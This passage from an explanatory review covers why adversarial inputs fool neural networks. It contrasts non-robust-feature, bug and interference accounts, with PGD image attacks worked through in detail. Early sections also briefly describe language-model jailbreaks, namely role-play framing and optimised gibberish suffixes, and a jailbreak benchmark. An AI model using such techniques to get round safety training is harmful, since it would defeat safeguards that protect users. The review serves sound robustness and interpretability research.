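# Do adversarial inputs work through meaningful concepts or through features no human would name?

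## What adversarial inputs are and what counts as explaining one

An adversarial input is an input deliberately altered or constructed to make a machine-learning model err or misbehave. The best-studied cases are photographs that image classifiers mislabel after a change too faint for people to notice. Newer cases are prompts that get a chatbot to drop its safeguards. Researchers can produce both on demand but disagree about why these inputs work, particularly about whether attacks exploit concepts a person could name, such as a wing or a harmful request, or statistical patterns that mean nothing to anyone.

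An attacker starts with a photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Together, these changes are called the perturbation. Under that limit, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used a standard attack to make a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, output a preselected wrong class in 99.6% of cases. A person still sees a dog in the altered picture, but the network might classify it as a plane.

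The attack finds its perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary training computes, for every weight in a network, which way to nudge it to reduce the error. PGD leaves the weights alone and does the same sum for the pixels. It works out how each pixel value affects the score of the target class, moves every value one small step in the useful direction, pulls back any value that has strayed past the limit, and repeats:

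$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_t, y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here $L$ is the network's error measured against the target class, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pull back inside the limit. Nakkiran took ten steps of 2/255 each. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the search from 100,000 random points around single images and repeatedly reached nearly the same error, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used the method for adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from perturbed images. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack.

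The second example is an attack on a language model. A safety-trained model refuses a direct request for help with a violent crime, but answers when the attacker wraps the same request in a role-play scene. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven known techniques on eight models with downloadable weights. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but results varied widely between models, and three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Some jailbreaks instead append an optimised suffix to the request. The suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that an automated search finds.

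The two examples count as failures by different standards. The standard for images is what a person would still see. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) requires that the altered image stay within a fixed distance of the original and keep its true class. A jailbreak has no such size limit and often no true class. It is adversarial because the model does what it was trained to refuse. Findings about pixel noise therefore do not automatically apply to prompts.

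### Features and the tools for finding them

Explanations of both kinds of attack use the word "feature", which researchers define loosely. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks, that the field has no satisfactory formal definition. An input feature is a measurable property of the input. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat it as a function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image is. An internal feature is the signal inside the network that tracks such a property, such as a quantity that rises when the image shows fur. A concept is a feature, in either sense, that people can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "harmful request".

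Internal features are represented in the activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A ResNet-18 reduces a photograph to 512 of them before it picks a class, and the language model Llama 3 8B passes 4,096 from layer to layer for each token (a word or part of a word). We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space. A direction is a vector in that space along which one feature grows stronger or weaker. For example, moving along the "is in French" direction makes the activations more like those of a French text. In this view, the activations are roughly a weighted sum, $h \approx \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength. Many networks appear to store more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition), so directions overlap and one feature affects the measured strength of another (interference).

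A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, for example whether a prompt is in French. Its builder has to choose that property in advance, which a sparse autoencoder doesn't require. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. One dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B model has an entry that responds to names of people and films the model has no information about. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

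Probes and dictionaries read activations, while steering and activation patching change them. Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs. For example, adding a large amount of Gemma's unknown-name direction makes the model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model completes "the capital of France is" while it receives activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the copied activations carry the information about the country. The test can't detect information that both runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

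### Prediction, robustness and names

Arguments about adversarial inputs often confuse three separate questions: whether a feature predicts the label, whether it survives a small perturbation, and whether people can name it. For many familiar features, the answer to all three is yes. One example is the colour of the sky, which Goh (2019) describes as an ordinary robust feature in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*.

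A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse the link. Ilyas and colleagues describe such features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". But their definition concerns only labels and perturbations, so it does not imply that humans can't understand the features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the weaker claim that these features are "generally" unrecognisable. If one hospital's scanner printed a very faint grid over every image, and that hospital treated the sickest patients, the grid would predict illness. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could erase it or draw it in, yet anyone who saw it with the contrast turned up would recognise it as a grid. Such cases may be rare in practice, but that would have to be measured.

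Adversarially robust classifiers do not necessarily categorize images as people do, either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026) took four adversarially trained classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which two of them confidently disagreed, with one labeling an image a lion, for instance, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time, compared with 48.6–51.3% for each classifier.

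The second figure needs care because the average across the four classifiers has to be about 50%: the two classifiers always disagree, and the person must side with one of them. The result is still informative because none of the four beat the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so a smaller gap remains.

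A name also doesn't make a feature the right one to use. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) mention a classifier that associates a green background with frogs. A green background is easy to name and predicts frogs in the data, but it is not part of being a frog.

### The change to the input and the feature it moves

Whether an attack appears to use a meaningful concept can depend on whether we examine the attacker's change to the input or the internal feature that this change affects. A role-play jailbreak is readable text, and it may work by weakening a signal inside the model that tracks "harmful request". A gibberish suffix might weaken the same signal, in which case its effect on the activations would involve a recognizable concept even though the text contains nothing a human would name. Similarly, noise that looks like television static could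 raise an internal signal for "wing" without adding anything wing-shaped to the picture.

The visible change can also be easier to name than it first appears. Nakkiran notes that planes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that makes a model label a dog as a plane may well make the picture slightly bluer.

A name for an internal feature, such as "harmful request", is a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Researchers usually choose the name by collecting the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this often yields a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in the network's activations, and that it invites people to project their own categories onto a network that may be using others.

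### Four kinds of evidence

An adversarial input transfers when it also works on models other than the one it was made for. In Nakkiran's experiment, 52.1% of the standard perturbations also pushed a freshly trained ResNet-18 to the same wrong class, so a quirk of one training run cannot be the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to predictive patterns that any model would learn from the same data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to similar arrangements of overlapping directions. A transfer rate alone is consistent with either explanation, and it does not show whether people could name what the models share.

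A more pointed test is whether a new model can learn from the perturbations. The experimenter perturbs pictures of dogs until a first model classifies them as planes, labels them "plane", and does the same across the classes. The experimenter then trains a second model on this apparently mislabelled set and tests it on clean photographs. If the second model does well, the perturbations must have carried something that predicts the classes. However, small perturbations can also carry faint traces of ordinary robust features, which confounds the result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that in one version of the experiment such traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of 88%. The test also measures only whether a feature predicts the class, so a green tint on the frog pictures would pass.

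Testing whether people can recognize an adversarial change helps show whether it can be named, though this applies only to the change to the input. Researchers show people the altered image, or the perturbation by itself with the contrast raised, and ask what they see. The answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Participants who must choose between two labels, as in the study by Reznik and colleagues, will pick one even if they would never have suggested either, so agreement above chance shows that they picked up some information, not that anyone plainly saw a lion. Models can also recognize images that people cannot. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, built heavily distorted images that a model still classified correctly, while the accuracy of a separate recognition system, used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to about 49%. The check with actual humans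 had five participants.

The remaining kind of evidence is causal control, which means changing an internal feature and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Reading a feature is much weaker evidence, because a probe can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the output. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents search autoencoder dictionaries, and reports that several agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but that very few of those features steered the model reliably.

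Successful steering can also be misleading. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined Gemma's unknown-name feature. Setting it far beyond the values it takes on natural prompts made the model decline questions, but setting it to values within that natural range barely changed the model's behaviour. They conclude that being able to control a behaviour through a feature does not show that the model uses the feature to produce it, and they propose stricter tests. One copies a feature's natural value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into a matched prompt that does not. Another disrupts the model at an early stage, restores only the feature later, and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

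That last design can be adapted to attacks. The adversarial input disrupts the feature, and researchers then restore the feature to its value before the attack and check whether the model recovers. They have to run the test on attacked inputs, because results from ordinary inputs may not hold there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that such interventions establish what matters "on a specified distribution", and an adversarial input is usually an attempt to leave that distribution.

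### Four accounts

Researchers have proposed many explanations for adversarial inputs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists several, including the near-linear behaviour of networks and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and adds its own. Four of the proposed explanations bear most directly on whether attacks work through features that humans can name.

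- Adversarial inputs reverse non-robust features, patterns that really do predict the label but that people do not notice.
- Adversarial inputs are bugs: they exploit flaws of one trained model without adding or removing any predictive pattern of the data.
- Adversarial inputs exploit interference, activating features in unusual combinations whose overlapping directions add up to a wrong answer.
- Adversarial inputs switch recognisable concepts inside the model on or off, such as the signal that a request is harmful.

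These accounts can be compatible. Ilyas and colleagues grant that some adversarial inputs are bugs, and Stevinson and colleagues present interference as a complement to explanations based on the data. A single attack could also fit several descriptions. For example, a faint pattern in the pixels might affect the output through overlapping directions and increase the signal for "wing" along the way.

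## Non-robust features, the predictive patterns people do not notice

Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so the classifier learns to use any pattern that helps, including ones a person would never look for. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this is enough to produce adversarial inputs, because networks learn to rely on faint predictive patterns that an attacker can overwrite with slight changes to the pixels. When a network labels an altered image of a dog as a plane, it is responding to a pattern that was associated with planes in the training data.

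### Definitions and a worked example

The definitions cover a task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its values across the dataset have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so its average over the data measures how well the two agree. (A feature that reliably disagrees is no loss, because its negative is then useful.) A feature is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

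$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum corresponds to the perturbation that hurts the feature most on each image. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$, which means that under attack it points, on average, to the wrong class.

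Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted vote among features. Ordinary training puts weight on any feature that agrees with the labels, even if an attacker can reverse it. Under adversarial training, relying on a feature that an attacker can reverse increases the loss.

The definitions grew out of a toy problem that *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used to show how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose each input consists of 401 numbers and has a label $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. The first number equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other 400 is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label only about 58% of the time. Averaging these 400 numbers leaves the mean at $0.2y$ but divides the standard deviation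 by $\sqrt{400} = 20$, reducing it to 0.05. Zero is then four standard deviations from the mean, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.997% of the time.

An attacker who can move every number by up to 0.4 can shift each weak feature by 0.4 against the label. This changes the feature's mean from $0.2y$ to $-0.2y$ and makes the average wrong about 99.997% of the time. The same shift reduces the first number from 1 to 0.6 at worst, so its sign does not change. Under the worst allowed shift, the usefulness of the average falls from about 0.97 to −0.97, and that of the first number falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

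A classifier trained for accuracy alone will therefore rely on the average and fail under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under the attack, however much data it has learned from. The more weak features there are, the smaller the shift the attacker needs. With 10,000 of them, means of $0.04y$ give the same accuracy, and a shift of 0.08 reverses them all. Real images also contain many numbers, with 3,072 in even a small CIFAR-10 photograph.

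Unlike these numbers, pixels are not independent, so Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to features very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored all features whose correlation fell below a certain strength. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated features also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker ones raised accuracy but reduced robustness. They note that with limited data, some of these weak correlations could come from noise in the sample. Such features would not help classify new images, so the account of Ilyas and colleagues would not cover them.

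### Filtering the non-robust features out

The toy problem establishes only that such features could exist. To look for them in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set and checked what new networks learned from it. Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so they used a trained network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of the ResNet-18, adversarially.
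2. Take a training image, say of a ship, and record the network's final activations, the ones from which it picks a class.
3. Take another training image at random, say of a frog, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same final activations as the ship.
4. Label the result "ship", and repeat for the whole training set.

The features that the robust network uses now have the ship's values. The features it ignores should still have the frog's values, which carry no information about the label because the frog was chosen at random. This assumes that adjusting the first group of features does not change the second, which the procedure cannot guarantee.

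The team then trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated everything with an ordinary network as the filter. Attack sizes in the table are distances across the whole image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2/255.

| Training | Clean images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
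|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on ordinary images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on ordinary images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training data gave an ordinarily trained network some resistance to adversarial inputs, and the control shows that the resistance does not come from editing the data as such. Engstrom and colleagues use the result to argue against explanations that blame a standard part of training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, regardless of the data, since the outcome changed even though those parts stayed the same.

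Later tests showed that this resistance was limited. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment, limiting how much the attack could change each pixel. Models trained on their robustified set had 42.2% accuracy under attacks of up to 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at 8/255. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and measured about 19% accuracy at a distance of 0.5. Without the usual random flips and crops during training, accuracy fell to 8%. They conclude that the data cannot be the only source of the vulnerability.

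Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation. They used the network trained on the robustified set as the filter for another round. The images it produced looked like those from an ordinary network, which suggests that it had gone back to using non-robust features. This can happen if the visible features are partly made up of non-robust ones, because a filter that keeps the visible features would then keep some non-robust ones too. If so, the account could still be right, but visible and non-robust features would not be separate ingredients of every photograph.

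### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only the non-robust features. They trained a second network on perturbed, apparently mislabelled images, which they made by attacking an ordinary ResNet-50 with 100 steps of PGD at a distance of 0.5.

In one version the target label is random, so a picture of a dog may get any of the ten labels, and what people see in the pictures is unrelated to the labels. In the other version, each class is relabeled as the next one on the list, so every dog becomes a "frog" and every frog a "horse". The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learns to call dog-shaped things frogs will misclassify every clean photograph of a dog.

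The new networks, which had seen only the relabelled images, then faced the original test photographs with their true labels. Guessing would give 10%.

| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% |

The replication closely matches the original for random targets. For fixed targets it falls ten points short, but its 33.4% accuracy is still more than three times chance. On nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Ilyas and colleagues measured 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for fixed ones. Their CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on a newer test set that other researchers had collected separately, so the networks had not merely exploited oddities of the usual test images.

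Engstrom and colleagues explain why such accuracy counts as evidence. If the attacked network had only been oversensitive to a pattern unrelated to real planes, a second network trained on the relabelled dogs would learn that this pattern means "plane". That would not help it classify clean photographs, so its accuracy would stay near 10%.

In the version with fixed targets, the two kinds of feature also predict different labels for a clean image. A network that relied on visible shapes would call a clean dog a "frog", the shifted label. Ilyas and colleagues found that the same network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of the test images and the true one for 43.7%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible shapes. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which changes of this size rarely fool, the network trained on the resulting images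 gave the shifted label for 65.5% of the test images and the true one for 5.8%. A network therefore does learn the visible rule when the perturbations give it little else to learn.

#### Traces of visible features

To measure how much the second network could have learned from faint traces of visible features, Goh took ten provably robust features, one for each class, from a robust linear classifier. He then trained a linear model on the relabelled images, using only the values of these ten features as input. This produced the 23.5% for random targets. Goh compares it with 88%, which is close to the figure for the nine ImageNet classes, but the CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so visible traces could account for a larger share than his comparison implies. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from such traces than a linear model can.

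With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed targets to have this effect. Their example is a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by at most 0.1. Under random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, and the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned class, which creates a small correlation that a network can learn. Under fixed targets, which swap the two labels, a dog labelled "cat" still has a value of at most −0.9, so a network that learns from this feature learns to associate dog values with the label "cat".

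The figure of 43.7%, or 33.4% in the replication, is therefore much better evidence than the higher 63.3%. The newer *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats the experiment with random targets on five medical datasets. It reports accuracies of 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Faint traces of visible anatomy could explain part of those results, and the experiment has no fixed-target version to rule this out.

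#### Copying the first network

Eric Wallace, another participant in the 2019 discussion of the paper, suggested that the second network might be distilling the first, that is, learning its behaviour from the labels it assigns. In one of his experiments, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. It can copy the first network's reliance on certain features, but it would do badly on real photographs if those features did not predict their classes.

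The reply is a convincing defence of predictive features. But Wallace's experiment also shows that labels can look absurd and still reflect a pattern people easily recognise. A digit classifier might label trousers as "1" because both are tall and narrow. Learning from labels that seem wrong is therefore not enough to show that a model uses patterns people can't recognise. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the case for such patterns depends on the small size of the perturbations and on the fixed targets.

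### Why attacks transfer, and where they stop

The toy problem shows how predictive patterns in the data would make attacks transfer from one classifier to another. Any accurate classifier must rely on the 400 weak features, so the same shift of 0.4 defeats all such classifiers, even if each learned from a different sample.

Ilyas and colleagues predicted from this that attacks made on a ResNet-50 would work best on architectures that are better at picking up the features it uses. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target images and, separately, measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each type. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often. Five architectures are weak evidence of a trend, and those that resemble a ResNet-50 could score high on both measures for some other reason. Nakkiran's perturbations,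 which he designed not to transfer, fit the same trend, since new networks learned almost nothing from them.

The shared features seem to depend on the type of training as much as on the photographs. Li and colleagues argue that usefulness for labelling is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. A meaningless mark stamped on every training image of one class would be an excellent predictor of that class without capturing anything about it. They propose that a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels, and they tried three such methods. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture, masked image modelling has it fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

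Li and colleagues used the filtering procedure to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on each version by all three methods and by ordinary labelling. They fitted a probe to each network's activations and measured its accuracy on clean test images as a fraction of what the same method achieved with ordinary training images. The lowest fraction for any method was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust features. When they extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network instead, another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy with them, but an ordinary classifier reached only 18.7%. Attacks also transferred well between three architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to each training method.

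Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for something like this four years earlier, when they wrote that a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some models learn. They define usefulness in terms of labels, so a feature that helps only with labelling still counts as useful. The low score also has a less damaging explanation. In the non-robust images, the visible picture is unrelated to the label and only the faint pattern matches it. A method that never sees labels has little reason to single out that pattern, so its representations may lack the information the probe needs, even though the images contain it.

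The study does undermine the idea that any competent learner must find the same features in the same photographs. The limits on transfer are also a matter of degree. An attack on a contrastive network's training objective lowered the network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version, which just pushed the activations away from those of the clean image, lowered it to 33.2%.

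### What the definition picks out

None of this describes what a non-robust feature looks like. Goh tried to construct some, using features simple enough to draw. A linear feature multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights $a$ form a picture. For such features, usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

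The first part is ordinary usefulness, and the second is the damage an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can do. The damage is large when a small change to the pixels can move the feature far compared with how much the feature varies between natural images.

Goh applied this to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He broke the images down into basic patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and plotted how useful and how fragile each pattern was. The fine ripples were fragile but nearly useless. No single pattern was both useful and fragile, so he used two methods to build features that were both.

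One way to build a useful non-robust feature is to add up many fragile patterns, each slightly linked to the label, as in the toy problem. Goh considers this closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, a measurement could combine the blueness of the sky with a faint ripple unrelated to the class. The blueness makes it predictive, but an attacker can raise or lower the measurement by changing the ripple. It counts as a useful non-robust feature even though its useful part has an everyday name.

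Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition includes such mixtures but maintain that their experiment rules them out. With fixed targets, an attack on the mixture would change only the ripple. The sky would stay the same but get the wrong label, so a network trained on the resulting images would fail on clean photographs. The real networks did not fail, so the attack must have changed something predictive. Goh agrees that the experiment separates the two cases, and says that finding a definition that does so is an open problem.

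### Can people name these features?

Ilyas and colleagues inferred that people can't name non-robust features from the small size of the perturbations and the fact that people still see the original class. They never asked anyone to name one. Both observations concern the altered photograph at normal contrast. A viewer who sees a dog and misses the perturbation might still recognise something in the perturbation alone, after enlargement, or in the average of a thousand perturbations towards the same class. Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as always noise-like, but this is researchers' impression of sample images, which nobody tested on a group of viewers.

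Engstrom and colleagues discuss networks that classify photographs from their high-frequency content alone, which is the fine detail that remains after a filter removes everything smooth. Such images look almost uniformly grey, but raising the contrast reveals the detail, as it would with the faint scanner grid.

The experiments support the narrower claim that a network can learn to classify photographs from changes too small for people to notice, even when everything people do notice points to the wrong answer. The accuracy figures would be the same whether those changes were thousands of weak cues with no common theme or a few faint textures that an attentive person could describe.

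This gap matters for the strongest conclusion Ilyas and colleagues draw. They argue that no explanation of a model can be "both human-meaningful and faithful" as long as the model relies on non-robust features, because people cannot make sense of an explanation that includes those features, and leaving them out misdescribes the model. They are particularly critical of methods that alter explanations to make them look sensible, since this may hide what the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues propose changing the training so that models rely on the features people use.

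Maps of the pixels that most affect a network's prediction lend the argument some support. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* compares these maps for two networks on a scan of a right kidney. The adversarially trained network's influential pixels cluster on relevant anatomy and stay there when an attacker perturbs the scan, while the ordinary network's look almost like noise and shift markedly. Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that such maps match what people see far better after adversarial training. But the maps show where a network is sensitive, not which feature it responds to, so a noisy map could come from a feature that is simple to describe but spread across the image.

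The answer also depends on what "meaningful" requires. In the toy problem, no one could recognise any of the 400 weak features, yet "the classifier averages them" is a complete and faithful explanation. If an explanation is meaningful as long as people can follow it, it can include features they don't recognise. Such features rule out a meaningful explanation only if each one must match a concept people already have, or if real networks combine their weak features in ways that no short description captures. The second condition is plausible for a network with millions of weights, but these experiments don't establish it.

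The argument also applies to interpretability research, the effort to reverse-engineer networks. If part of a network's accuracy comes from features that match no human concept, an analyst who relies on intuition will either miss them or give them misleading names, and working harder will not help. A full account of the network might still exist, but not in terms that people can grasp intuitively. On this view, researchers who want networks they can understand should train them to be robust, even if that lowers their accuracy. In the medical study, adversarial training reduced accuracy on tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded versions of the same slides.

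## Adversarial inputs that exploit flaws of one trained model

Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network and almost no other, and argued that they exploit accidents of that network's training. Crawford and colleagues call such inputs adversarial bugs. If every adversarial input worked by reversing predictive patterns in the data, networks trained on the same data should often make the same mistakes.

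### Fooling one network and sparing its copies

An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane uses anything that raises the network's score for "plane", including patterns that other networks have learned too. To exclude those patterns, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s, which differed from the attacked network $f$ only in their random starting weights. His search then minimised a sum of two errors:

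$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards "plane", and the second keeps the ten copies predicting the true class, "dog". Making the picture bluer might reduce the first term, but it would increase the second if the copies also associate blue with planes. The search therefore favours changes that affect $f$ alone.

With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, these perturbations fooled $f$ in 98.6% of cases, almost as often as an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then tried them on a newly trained ResNet-18 that he had not used in the search. Only 0.8% produced the target class, compared with 52.1% of ordinary perturbations. When he limited each perturbation's overall size instead of the change per pixel value, the figures were 1.7% and 82.5%.

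He also trained new networks on the perturbed images, using the fixed-target version of the relabelling experiment, in which every dog becomes a "frog".

| Attack used to make the training images | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to label dog shapes as frogs and learned almost nothing about real frogs. Nakkiran's result for ordinary attacks also showed less reliance on non-robust features than Ilyas and colleagues found. Their network matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones, while Nakkiran's relied more on visible shapes and so matched the shifted labels more often. Nakkiran used a smaller network and ten attack steps instead of 100, so how strongly a network relies on non-robust features seems to depend on such choices.

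The second term of the search may partly explain the 2.5% accuracy. It rewards anything that makes the copies more confident in "dog", so the perturbation may strengthen dog patterns in an image labelled "frog". That could push accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, even if the image also contained some frog patterns. Crawford and colleagues ran a version with random target labels, so the original class did not predict the label. The new network reached 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks, so Nakkiran's perturbations contained almost nothing useful for classifying photographs.

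### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data contain no fragile pattern to exploit. Each image is a CIFAR-sized square, either all black (pixel values near −1) or all white (near +1). Random noise changes each value by up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks whether the average value is positive will recognise the colour even if an attacker changes every value by almost 0.9.

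Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such squares until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 per value then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

After that first pass, the network could reduce its error further only by memorising the thousand or so mislabelled squares. The pixel noise made this possible, because without it a mislabelled black square would be identical to a correctly labelled one. With the noise, two black squares differ by an average of about 0.07 per value, so the network's output has to change from one class to the other over a very short distance, and an attacker can exploit that steep change.

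Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* that fitting wrong labels creates adversarial vulnerability for any data distribution. They also find that wrong labels scattered uniformly at random, like those in the squares, do more harm than typical real-world labelling errors. The squares therefore probably exaggerate how much fitting wrong labels contributes to the vulnerability of networks trained on photographs.

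The example also exposes a weakness in how Ilyas and colleagues define a useful non-robust feature. The overfitted network's output counts as one, because it predicts the colour of an ordinary square and a tiny perturbation reverses it. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, someone can construct a fragile function that gives the same values on the data. He wants a definition that depends only on the data, but says he knows of no satisfactory one.

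### The reply

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed that useful non-robust features exist and are at least partly responsible for adversarial vulnerability, not that adversarial inputs cannot be bugs. They argued that removing bugs, for example by reducing overfitting, would therefore not solve the problem. They added that the squares network becomes vulnerable only when the data contain label noise and the network overfits, which fits their view that the dataset matters.

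They also argue that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and features, because new networks no longer learned anything from the perturbations that stopped transferring. This is fair, but the two measurements are not very independent, since both depend on whether other networks, trained on similar images in a similar way, respond to the perturbation.

The result is better evidence against Wallace's suggestion that the second network merely copies the first. Like ordinary attacked images, Nakkiran's images carry the labels the first network gives them. If matching those labels were enough to reproduce the first network's decisions, training on his images should have worked too.

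### How often ordinary attacks use bugs

Nakkiran had to search for bugs deliberately. To find out how often standard attacks use them, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their output probabilities. Writing this average as $\tilde f$, they score each attack by how much it changes:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{original}}),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{perturbed}})\big)}{\rho}$$

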